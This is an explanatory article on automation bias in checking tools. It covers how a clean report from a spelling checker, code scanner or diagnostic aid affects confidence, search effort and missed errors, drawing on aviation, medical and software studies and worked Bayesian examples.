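# Automation bias in checking tools: what a clean report does to confidence and to the search for errors

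## What a clean report is and how automation bias is defined

Automation bias is the tendency to give the output of an automated aid more weight than it deserves and to neglect other evidence. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots, but it can affect anyone who uses software to check work. Suppose someone types "the recipe came form my aunt" in a letter, runs a spelling checker, sees no underlined words and sends the letter. The software worked as intended. Macmillan's *Spell checkers*, a page of advice for writers, explains that these programs flag words missing from their dictionaries, and "form" is in the dictionary. Newer checkers that consider the surrounding words catch many, but not all, such slips. Researchers want to know whether the same person, without a checker, would have reread the letter and noticed the error.

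### The basic terms, applied to one letter

A checker is any automated tool that inspects a piece of work and reports suspected defects, each of which is called a finding. Examples include spelling checkers, tools that scan spreadsheets for broken formulas, and software that marks possible tumours on an X-ray.

Say the letter has 200 words and four of them are wrong: "recieved", "tommorow", "definately" and "form". The checker underlines the three misspellings. It also underlines "briam", the name of a vegetable dish, which Macmillan gives as an example of a correct word that software may turn into "Brian". That underline is a false alarm, or false positive, which is a finding where there is no defect. The checker's failure to underline "form" is a miss, or false negative, which is a real defect that goes unreported. The term also covers defects that people miss.

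| | Underlined | Not underlined |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong words | 3 | 1 ("form") |
| 196 sound words | 1 ("briam") | 195 |

Two rates summarise the table. Sensitivity is the share of real defects that the checker reports, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it leaves alone, here 195 out of 196, or 99.5%. When a checker reports nothing, sensitivity matters most, but users rarely know its value, because calculating it requires counting every defect, including those nobody has found. The 75% also combines two different results, since this checker caught every misspelling in the letter but could not catch a correctly spelled wrong word.

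The sentence about the aunt has no underline, while other sentences do. It is an unmarked part, meaning a part of the work with no finding in a report that has findings elsewhere. The writer then corrects the three misspellings, sets the program to ignore "briam" and runs it again. This time the program underlines nothing, although the letter still contains "form". This is a clean report, meaning a checker's report that covers a whole piece of work and contains no findings.

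Many clean reports come about in this way, after a round of corrections. The second run feels like a fresh inspection, but it adds no evidence about the word "form", because the program repeated the same test and got the same result.

### Omission and commission

Research on automation bias began in aviation. By the 1990s the industry had automated much of the work of flying to reduce human error, and a group of psychologists suspected that the new systems were also causing new errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, called the phenomenon "recently documented" and defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people use the machine's output as a mental shortcut instead of looking for themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a much later paper on automated advice in hiring,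 quotes this definition in full.

Two kinds of error follow from the shortcut. Linda Skitka defines them in *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of this work. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive or warning without verifying it, or despite contradictory information. The writer who leaves "form" in the letter because it has no underline makes an omission error. Changing "briam" to "Brian" because the software suggested it would be a commission error.

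Current definitions still cover both overlooking problems that a tool did not flag and acting on its bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and it mentions people who made each kind of error. Its examples of overlooked problems come from aviation and monitoring systems that did not use AI.

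Studies of automation bias have come to focus on commission errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues that proposed measuring automation bias by counting the cases in which wrong output overturns an initially correct judgement. This measure is simple because the experimenter has a before and an after for every case, but it cannot detect omission errors. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), which compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges this limitation. Its respondents never had an opportunity to correct anything before an AI recommendation appeared, so the design captured only commission errors. A result about "automation bias" may therefore have no bearing on what happens when a checker flags nothing.

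### Why a clean report invites omission errors

Engineers and psychologists who study alarms distinguish two ways of agreeing with a machine. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls agreeing with an alert compliance and agreeing with a state of "all is well" reliance. Relying on a clean report is correct and saves time if the letter has no errors, but it leads to an omission error if the letter has some.

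A clean report is tempting to accept partly because checking it takes so much work. A finding is a claim about one place, so the writer can look at "briam", remember the dish and dismiss the underline in a second. A clean report amounts to a claim about all 200 words, and the writer can verify it only by reading them all, which is the work the checker was supposed to save.

Experience does little to correct the habit of trusting a clean report. Users of a spelling checker see its false alarms on the screen, so they soon learn that it wrongly flags names and foreign words. They learn that it missed an error only if somebody later finds the error and remembers that the checker had passed it. A writer can therefore accept hundreds of clean reports and never become more cautious, even though some of the reports were wrong.

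*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. This effect is reportedly strongest when the system offers reassurance by reporting a case as normal, but the paper takes that claim from earlier work and gives no figures for it.

### Complacency and justified trust

Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias, and writers do not always distinguish the two. Complacency is poor monitoring, in which someone stops watching a system carefully because it has worked well so far. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors: when the system is generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Automation bias concerns how much weight someone gives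 the output in a judgement, and it can affect people who have monitored the system well. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

The distinction is hard to observe when the report is clean. If one writer doesn't reread the letter, and another rereads it expecting it to be correct and misses the mistaken "form", both letters go out with the same error. Only a record of what each writer looked at would distinguish the two cases.

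Trust is different again because it can be deserved. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand completely, and they identify inappropriate reliance as the problem. Somebody who stops hunting for misspellings because the checker catches nearly all of them is using the tool reasonably. The same person goes wrong by extending that trust to correctly spelled wrong words, which a dictionary lookup does not test. Trust may be justified for one class of defect but not for another, even though a clean report looks the same in both cases.

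Overreliance means depending on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, uses a stricter, case-by-case definition, under which people over-rely whenever they accept incorrect advice. If a checker gives a wrong clean report once in a thousand times and a reader accepts that one, the stricter definition counts it as overreliance. Yet accepting such reports may have been a sensible policy, depending on how much harm an undetected error would do. A count of accepted errors does not establish how much a clean report should raise confidence. That is calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

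A missed error does not prove automation bias, because people also miss errors when they work without a checker. A miss counts as an omission error only if it happened because the checker did not flag the problem. To show this, an experimenter needs a comparison group that inspects the same work without a checker.

### Three outcomes that studies measure

Experiments on people who check work measure three things. Stated confidence is how sure people say they are that the work is correct, usually on a rating scale. Search effort is what they do to find errors, which researchers can measure by reading time, reference pages opened or eye tracking. Errors missed is the number of real defects that remain at the end, which experimenters can count because they plant defects in advance.

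A clean report does not always raise confidence, greater confidence does not always reduce searching, and less searching does not always mean more missed errors. A writer may feel surer and still proofread because the letter is going to a judge. Another may feel no surer but skim for lack of time. Less searching does no harm if the checker has already caught every error, or if this reader would never have spotted the remaining ones. A reader can also miss more errors in the same reading time if their attention is on something else.

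Skitka found such a split in a simulated flight-monitoring task with 80 undergraduates. Half had an automated aid that prompted them about events on the display, and half worked without one. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Their questionnaire answers did not reflect this difference. Students with the aid estimated that it was about 81% reliable in announcing events, below the true figure of 94%, and the two groups reported equal effort.

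The effort questions covered whether students had tried to track better and respond faster on every trial, but not how often they had looked at the gauges, so actual searching may well have dropped. Students also did not rate their confidence in individual decisions. The experiment shows that a low opinion of an aid's reliability does not protect against omission errors, but it does not show that opinions and errors are unrelated. Within the aided group, students who felt more strongly that the aid made their responses accurate tended to miss more events.

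*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust, an attitude, and dependence, the behaviour of acting on a system's output. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A researcher who improved a checker and then asked users how much they trusted it would therefore probably overestimate how much their behaviour had changed. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude that measures of trust in AI advice do not show whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

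Trust in a checker is not quite the same as confidence in a particular piece of work. A person can have little trust in a spelling checker and be certain of a letter that two colleagues have read. Even with a low correlation across people, each person could search less after a clean report than after no report. Testing this requires an experiment that measures searching directly.

### A clean report and an unmarked part

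Much of the evidence on omission errors concerns unmarked parts, as in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe from lists of medicines for nine invented patients. Every list contained one medicine that the patient should not receive. In some scenarios the prescribing software raised an alert for that medicine, in others there was no checking, and in others the software was faulty. The students could look up any medicine in a reference work, and the researchers had advised them to double-check the alerts against it.

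Students failed to catch the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios when they worked without checking software, in 8.3% when the software gave correct alerts, and in 77.8% when it was faulty. A miss counts as an omission error only if it happened because the software gave no warning. The rise of nearly 29 percentage points over unaided work shows that the faulty software caused additional misses.

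However, the faulty software both missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one on the same list. The study therefore presented a report that left the dangerous medicine unmarked, but never a clean report. Skitka's simulation didn't present a clean report either, because the aid announced 94 events besides the six it missed.

There are reasons to expect the two situations to differ. An alert elsewhere on the list can take time and attention away from the dangerous medicine. On that ground alone, users should miss more errors in the unmarked part of a list with alerts than in a list with a clean report. But an alert also keeps the user working on the list, while a clean report leaves nothing to resolve and offers a natural place to stop. A false alarm, if the user recognises it, shows that the software makes mistakes, and a clean report gives no such warning. A clean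 report can also be ambiguous in a way that a marked page is not, because a screen with no underlines may mean that the letter has no errors or that somebody has switched off the checker.

These considerations support opposite conclusions, and reasoning alone does not show which is stronger. The increase that Lyell and colleagues measured cannot be used as an estimate for clean reports. Such an estimate would require two groups to inspect the same defective work, one with a running checker that reports nothing and one without the checker.

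## How much a clean report should raise confidence

To judge whether people trust a clean report too much, we need to know how much trust it deserves. We can calculate that from how common defects were before the check, how often the checker flags defective work, and how often it flags sound work by mistake.

Suppose an office produces 100 spreadsheets and 30 of them contain a defect. Its checker has a sensitivity of 60%, so it flags 18 of the 30 and misses 12. It also raises false alarms on 10% of the 70 sound spreadsheets, which is 7, and gives the other 63 clean reports. The office therefore gets 75 clean reports, 12 of them for defective spreadsheets. A clean report lowers the chance of a defect from 30% to 16%.

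Bayes' rule does the same sum for any numbers. If p is the share of work that is defective, s the checker's sensitivity and f its rate of false alarms on sound work, then:

P(defect, given a clean report) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the defective work that passes, and the denominator is all the work that passes. Equivalently, a clean report multiplies the odds of a defect by (1 − s)/(1 − f). In the office, this ratio is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so the odds fall from 30:70 to 12:63. The closer the ratio is to 1, the less a clean report should raise confidence.

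| Sensitivity | Defective spreadsheets that pass | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 of 30 | 30% |
| 40% | 18 of 30 | 22% |
| 60% | 12 of 30 | 16% |
| 90% | 3 of 30 | 5% |

The false alarm rate also matters, though it is easy to overlook because a clean report contains no false alarms. If the 60% checker wrongly flagged half of the sound spreadsheets, only 35 of them would pass alongside the 12 defective ones, and a spreadsheet with a clean report would have a 26% chance of being defective.

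Each bad spreadsheet in the example also has only one defect. If a spreadsheet had three, and the checker caught or missed each independently, it would miss all three only 6% of the time. A clean report is therefore much stronger evidence against several defects than against a single one.

### What the checker can detect

In the top row of the table, a clean report leaves the chance of a defect at 30%. The checker flags 10% of defective spreadsheets and 10% of sound ones, so a clean report is equally likely whether or not the spreadsheet has a defect.

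A checker can be in that position for one kind of defect and be excellent for another. Say that 18 of the 30 bad spreadsheets have broken formulas, all of which the checker catches, and 12 have mistyped figures, none of which it catches. Its overall sensitivity is still 60%, and the chance of a defect after a clean report is still 16%, but every remaining defect is a mistyped figure. The chance of a mistyped figure has risen from 12 in 100 to 12 in 75, because the checker has removed 25 other spreadsheets. Someone who takes the clean report as general reassurance will worry less about mistyped figures, even though they are now more likely.

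A clean report from a real checker can be almost no evidence that a particular defect is absent. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran code scanners on about 20,000 versions of C and C++ programs, half with a known vulnerability and half after its repair. One scanner, the 2026 release of CodeQL, reported something in the relevant files of 20.7% of the vulnerable versions and 21.3% of the repaired ones. Vulnerable versions made up 50.0% of all versions and 50.1% of those with no findings, so a clean report gave no reason to be more confident that the known vulnerability was gone. This is a severe test, since a program and its repaired version may differ by only a few lines, and a finding in repaired code may point to some other real defect. CodeQL might do better at separating careful projects from careless ones.

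The scope of a clean report also depends on what the checker could read. Another scanner in the study, Semgrep, logged parsing problems or timeouts in 79% of cases, yet every run ended with a success status. In 109 cases it scanned no files, and the result looked like any other report with no findings.

Adding checkers helps only if they can detect defects that the others miss. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a test of nine widely used free code checkers, run with standard settings on programs with 31 planted defects. The nine together detected 8 of the defects, and a dedicated checker detected the other 23. Each free tool covers only some programming languages, and none had rules specific to the projects.

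### Work revised until it passes

So far the clean report has been the checker's first result, but often it is the last of several. Suppose the office's staff deal with whatever the checker reports and run it again until it reports nothing. All 100 spreadsheets then have clean reports, whether sound or defective, so the final report is no evidence that a spreadsheet is sound. The number still defective depends on the repairs. It is 12 if the staff properly fixed the 18 reported defects, and 30 if they only rearranged formulas until the findings went away.

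Some work is restarted from scratch after each failure, which is common with AI-written code, where a system can generate programs until one passes the tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance that the accepted attempt is correct. When every attempt is equally likely to succeed, that chance cannot exceed the share of correct work among everything the checker accepts. In the office that share is 63 out of 75, or 84%. Making more attempts raises the chance that one will pass without making the accepted attempt more likely to be correct.

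In practice, a pass after several attempts can be less trustworthy than a pass at the first, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an office's spreadsheets are easy to build, with a 10% chance of a defect at each attempt, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The average is 30%, and a spreadsheet that passes at the first attempt has a 16% chance of a defect. One that passes only at the third attempt has a 26% chance, because it is probably one of the hard ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that AI-written programs were more prone to false passes on tasks that needed more attempts. They used a larger set of hidden tests to catch the wrong programs that had passed. When they counted a wrong program as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

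In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents rewrite ten standard Linux programs from the manuals. A separate agent audited each program and sent it back for revision until its verdict was "accept". The new version of make, a tool that builds software from source code, passed all of its agent-written tests and went through more than 20 rounds of audit, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps when they used it on the Linux kernel and other real software, and fixing them took about another week. They concluded that an "accept" is not strong evidence that a program is complete. The revisions did do some good, since the finished programs were typically as reliable as the human-written originals, and often more so, when the researchers fed them random input.

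A growing number of passed checks can be equally misleading. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) reports on three earlier versions of its own testing software. They passed all their checks (15, 41 and 62 respectively) but contained nine defects in total, all of which AI-assisted reviews found.

### When a checker does harm

A clean report can be decent evidence and still leave the work worse off, if people search less because of it. Let h be the share of defects that a person finds working alone, and h′ the share that the person still finds among the defects the checker missed. Alone, the person lets through 1 − h. With a checker, a defect gets through only if the checker misses it and then the person does too, which happens to (1 − s)(1 − h′) of them. This assumes that the person acts correctly on every genuine finding. The pair lets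 fewer defects through only if:

(1 − s)(1 − h′) < 1 − h

If someone who finds half of all defects alone stops looking once there is a checker, h′ is zero. A checker that catches 60% of defects then reduces the share that get through from 50% to 40%, while one that catches 40% raises it to 60%.

Using a checker can reduce the number of defects found only if the checker finds fewer than the person would alone, and even then only if the person's effort drops steeply. With the 40% checker, the pair still does better than the person alone as long as the person finds more than one in six of the defects that the checker missed. Skilled people have more to lose, because the more defects they find alone, the more the checker must find before they can stop looking without lowering the total.

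The condition also applies to each kind of defect separately, where it is much harder to meet. For a kind that the checker cannot detect, s is zero and the condition becomes h′ > h, so any reduction in searching lets more of those defects through. A spelling checker can reduce the total number of errors in a letter while increasing the number of correctly spelled wrong words. The total is a poor measure of the damage if one of those words is "not" for "now".

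### Why people and checkers miss the same defects

Someone who finds half of all defects will usually find less than half of those the checker missed, even when searching as carefully as ever, because defects that are hard for the checker to find are often hard for a person to find too.

In a hypothetical set of 100 defects, 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. A person finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. One checker finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while another finds 30% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Both checkers have a sensitivity of 60%.

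| | Checker misses | Person then finds | Pair lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker better at easy defects | 5 easy, 35 hard | 4 easy, 7 hard | 29 |
| Checker better at hard defects | 35 easy, 5 hard | 28 easy, 1 hard | 11 |

If difficulty played no part, the pair would let through 20 errors. With the first checker, h′ is only 27.5%, even though the person searches exactly as before and still catches every error they would have caught alone. A low h′ is therefore not in itself a sign of automation bias.

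Evidence from mammography supports the first row as the realistic one. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) found that readers working without the software recalled 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly and 46% of those on images it had left unmarked. A chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues in *Computer Aided Detection* concludes that designers should tune a tool to the cases people get wrong, even if its average accuracy doesn't improve.

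A second opinion also adds less when both checkers tend to miss the same errors. After one clean report, the office's chance of a defect was 16%. A second clean report would lower it to 8% if it came from a checker with the same error rates but independent mistakes, while running the first checker again would leave it at 16%. Most second opinions fall in between. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI in economic theory, warns that a flawed step shared by the system proposing a proof and the system attacking it would go undetected.

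The same applies to a person who reads a spreadsheet, finds nothing wrong and then sees a clean report. If the person's mistakes and the checker's were independent, the chance of a defect would now be about 9%. With the first checker in the table, it is about 12%.

### Reliance and compliance

The distinction between compliance with warnings and reliance on silence goes back to Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) links undue compliance to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors.

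Compliance should depend on the chance that a finding is genuine, which in the office is 18 out of 25, or 72%. Reliance should depend on the chance that work with no findings is sound, which is 63 out of 75, or 84%.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate how far each response should go. They treat the person as a second detector with a threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the person calls something a defect. A clean report should raise that threshold by a factor of (1 − f)/(1 − s), the inverse of the odds ratio from Bayes' rule. In the office the factor is 2.25, so the odds that a formula is wrong, judging by its appearance alone, should have to be 2.25 times as high before anyone reports it. The factor depends only on the checker's error rates, not on the person's skill or the consequences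 of mistakes.

A person overtrusts a checker when they move their threshold further than its error rates justify. In Meyer and Kuchar's model, someone who overtrusts a checker much weaker than themselves can do worse than they would alone. Undertrusting such a checker makes almost no difference to their performance, because the checker could add little. The model assumes that the person and the checker make mistakes independently, so the right adjustment will differ when both tend to miss the same defects.

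People do not keep their responses to alarms and to clean reports as separate as the theory says they should. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red signal announced "threat" or a green signal announced "no threat". In two of the groups, the green signal was right 90% of the time. Students relied on it in the group whose red signal was right 95% of the time, but in the group whose red signal was right only 75% of the time, the false alarms led them to ignore the green signal as well.

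The students also gave the signals too little weight overall, which is the opposite of automation bias, and would have scored better by always following them. However, they learned after every image whether they had been right, whereas someone who accepts a wrong clean report may never find out.

### When trusting silence is rational

Thresholds concern evidence that a person has already seen, but a clean report can also affect whether they look at all. There is a good argument that looking less is sensible. People learn from experience that when a tool flags nothing, there is usually nothing to find, so they spend their limited time elsewhere. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance".

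The office's numbers show how strong the argument can be. Suppose that rereading a spreadsheet takes an hour. Without a checker, rereading all 100 turns up 15 defects, or one for every 7 hours of work. The 75 with clean reports contain 12 defects, and if those are mostly hard ones, as with the first checker in the table, the reader will find about 3, or one for every 23 hours. If an undetected defect causes 10 hours of trouble later, staff should reread unchecked spreadsheets but not the ones with clean reports. If it causes 100 hours, they should reread both.

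On this view, telling people to ignore a clean report is bad advice. The chapter *Computer Aided Detection* calls such an instruction potentially "normatively incorrect" and says it is doubtful that people could follow it, since their reaction to the absence of marks may be involuntary.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people know the checker's error rates, at least roughly. According to the same chapter, users learn from experience that the tool can be wrong, but also that it is usually right. They learn to recognise its failures most easily in cases they could have handled without it.

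Missed defects alone can't show that reliance has become a bias. An experimenter who secretly makes a checker worse and then counts the errors has measured the harm from a failure, not whether people's trust was unreasonable. Better evidence would be that a clean report raises people's confidence, or reduces their searching, by more than the checker's error rates in ordinary use justify. So would evidence that people don't adjust when they should, such as by searching less for defects they know the checker can't detect, or searching no harder when the stakes rise or searching becomes easier.

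Skitka's flight simulation comes fairly close to that last case. The students with an aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always right, and checking a gauge took only a glance. They still missed far more of the unannounced events than students without an aid. But they were also busy with a tracking task, so even a glance took some attention away from it.

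## How attention shifts when a checker is present

### The cockpit experiments

In a flight simulation that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students did three tasks at once. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed one button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone, where it stayed for 10 seconds if nobody reacted. Only half of the students had an automated aid, which announced these events in a corner of the screen and recommended a response.

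Students missed the six unannounced events 41% of the time with the aid and 3% of the time without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). A miss meant no reaction at all, because pressing the wrong button still counted as noticing an event. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed about 65% of them.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than students who didn't on the 88 events where it was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. The harm on those 12 events can't be seen from the total score alone.

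Students who had the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, so any attention it freed from the gauges did not visibly improve their flying.

Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. Her group also suspected that people share responsibility with a computer as they would with a colleague, and so make less effort. The questionnaire gives this some support, since students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). But they answered after the flights, so some may just have been describing how they had behaved.

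In a second experiment, all 144 students had the aid and some worked in pairs. On average, each crew missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a partner made no significant difference, perhaps because the partner also had multiplication problems to solve. Training that explained omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions crews followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it had no effect on omission errors.

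Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction did not help either, which is unsurprising because the aid displayed no instruction when it missed an event. A reminder that appears only beside findings will likewise be absent from a clean report.

Professional pilots also acted against their own stated standards. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire, and the pilots wrote afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose one. This was a commission error, so it provides little evidence about what people do when a checker reports nothing, but it is another reason to doubt that people check the way they say they do.

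### How checking declines with experience

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and most forms of automation bias share a basis in attention. On their account, people who work with an aid give less attention to the information they would need to catch its mistakes. How much less depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

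*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how reduced checking could develop. Each time the aid is right, people trust it a little more and check a little less. Checking less does no harm while the aid keeps being right, so the habit grows. A visible failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. A wrong clean report rarely has this effect because it usually goes undiscovered.

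Their experiments used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the aid proposed a diagnosis, and engineering students could test it against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the computer's log recorded which ones each student opened. The researchers had the aid give a series of correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

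In the second experiment, 11 of 88 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. The researchers stopped the simulation at that point and asked what the readings had been. Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not recall them correctly. One knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and had accepted it anyway.

Three of the four students with faulty recall remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the real flow was much lower. The researchers attribute this to inattention, with students opening the readings out of habit and not really processing them. The students might instead have registered the flow and then misremembered it, but timings from the first experiment favour inattention. In that experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, while those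 who accepted it spent no longer than when the aid was right.

Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail once, 2 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The students who had seen it fail gradually regained their trust in the aid as it gave more correct diagnoses, but they kept opening nearly all the necessary readings. A trust questionnaire would not have shown this lasting change in behaviour.

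A wrong diagnosis is much easier to test than a clean report. For most faults, students needed only two to four readings to test the diagnosis, and most students opened them. Testing a clean report means going through the whole work, so more people may skip it, although this experiment could not measure that.

### Looking without seeing

The students who opened the readings without taking them in resemble people in research on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible because attention is on another task. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count the passes between basketball players in white shirts. About half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

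In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one scan. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. In a later study, 34 of 699 anesthesiology staff reported an inserted gorilla.

These results show that experts can look directly at something large and strange without noticing it. No one in either study had a checker, so the results can't show that a clean report makes such failures more common.

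The experiments also differ from ordinary checking in what people expect. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) use "inattentional blindness" only for missing objects that are completely unexpected and that people do not need to detect for their main task. A missed tumour does not qualify if the person was looking for a fracture but had instructions to report anything else unusual. By that definition, a writer who rereads a letter for mistakes and overlooks "form" has not shown inattentional blindness, because the writer was looking for mistakes. Many of the medical studies that Hults and colleagues reviewed do not meet the definition either.

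A task can narrow what people notice. Hults and colleagues cite a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object when asked to look for a melanoma. They also describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average. A clean report might have the opposite effect to such an instruction by suggesting that nothing is left to find.

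What people notice also depends on what they are already looking at. In laboratory tasks, people who track black shapes and ignore white ones notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. If the same holds for checking documents, someone working through a list of marked misspellings should be more likely to spot another misspelling than a wrong date. The list would then draw attention to the kind of error the checker already handles well. This problem would arise only when the checker reports errors, because a clean report gives people no list to work through.

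### Searching less and explaining away

A clean report can make a reviewer miss a defect because the reviewer may search less, or may notice a sign of the defect and explain it away. Suppose a spreadsheet total leaves out the last row. One reviewer sees the clean report and never examines the total. Another examines it and thinks it looks low, but remembers the clean report and decides that somebody must have excluded the row on purpose.

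Explaining away a sign of error is sometimes reasonable, since Meyer and Kuchar's model sets a higher threshold for concluding that something is wrong after a clean report. It is a mistake if the checker could not have detected a missing row.

Eye tracking can help distinguish different kinds of misses. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes how the radiology researcher Harold Kundel and his colleagues classified missed abnormalities. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, they linger or return, but the reader still doesn't report it. When clinicians searched chest X-rays for nodules, about 30% of their misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

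Those clinicians had no checker, so long looks followed by a wrong decision are common even without one. If people made more search errors with a clean report than without one, that would suggest they were searching less. More decision errors would suggest they were explaining away what they saw.

A long look at a defect does not prove that the reader consciously suspected anything, so gaze data alone is not enough. Asking people what they made of the defect would help if they were asked immediately, but asking them where they looked would be almost useless. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the places they thought they had looked at. They did no better than when guessing where someone else would have looked.

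| Observation | Searching less | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze, or a log of what the person opened | Never reaches the defect, or passes over it | Stays on the defect or returns to it |
| Answer when asked about it immediately | Cannot describe it | Describes it and gives a harmless explanation |
| Clean report arrives after the person has listed all suspicions | Defect stays on the list | Person removes it from the list |

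The space-capsule students who opened all the readings but could not recall them correctly fall between the two categories. They are closer to searching less, because they had stopped paying attention to the readings. Their case also shows that requiring reviewers to open every page would not be enough to ensure that they pay attention.

The last row of the table depends on withholding the report until the search is over. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports fewer misses with that order, as expected if early marks had been cutting searches short. There is also some evidence for explaining away. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants more often called a cancer benign when the image had an incorrect computer mark. The same laboratory did not find this in all its experiments,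 and the result may not apply to images with no mark.

### Eye tracking with and without computer marks

The most direct eye-tracking evidence of harm comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of 10 experienced mammogram readers in the British health service's screening programme while giving them some incorrect AI suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers detected fewer cancers and had lower rates of fixation (pausing the eyes on one spot), which fits with their having searched less.

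Other studies disagree on whether computer marks reduce searching in general. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared mammogram readings with and without AI. Twelve radiologists read images from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*. With AI, they looked longer at regions containing lesions, covered less of the breast overall, and were more accurate.

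In a smaller pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, first with boxes marking possible nodules, which supposedly came from an AI, and then without boxes at least two weeks later. On images where a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Because all three read the images with boxes first, some of the extra time may reflect unfamiliarity with the task.

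Searching less of an image is not necessarily worse. Wu and Wolfe note that experts tend to look at less of an image than beginners because they know where abnormalities occur. In one study, radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue, and that portion contained 75% of the nodules. Searching less matters if the checker is likely to miss something in the neglected areas.

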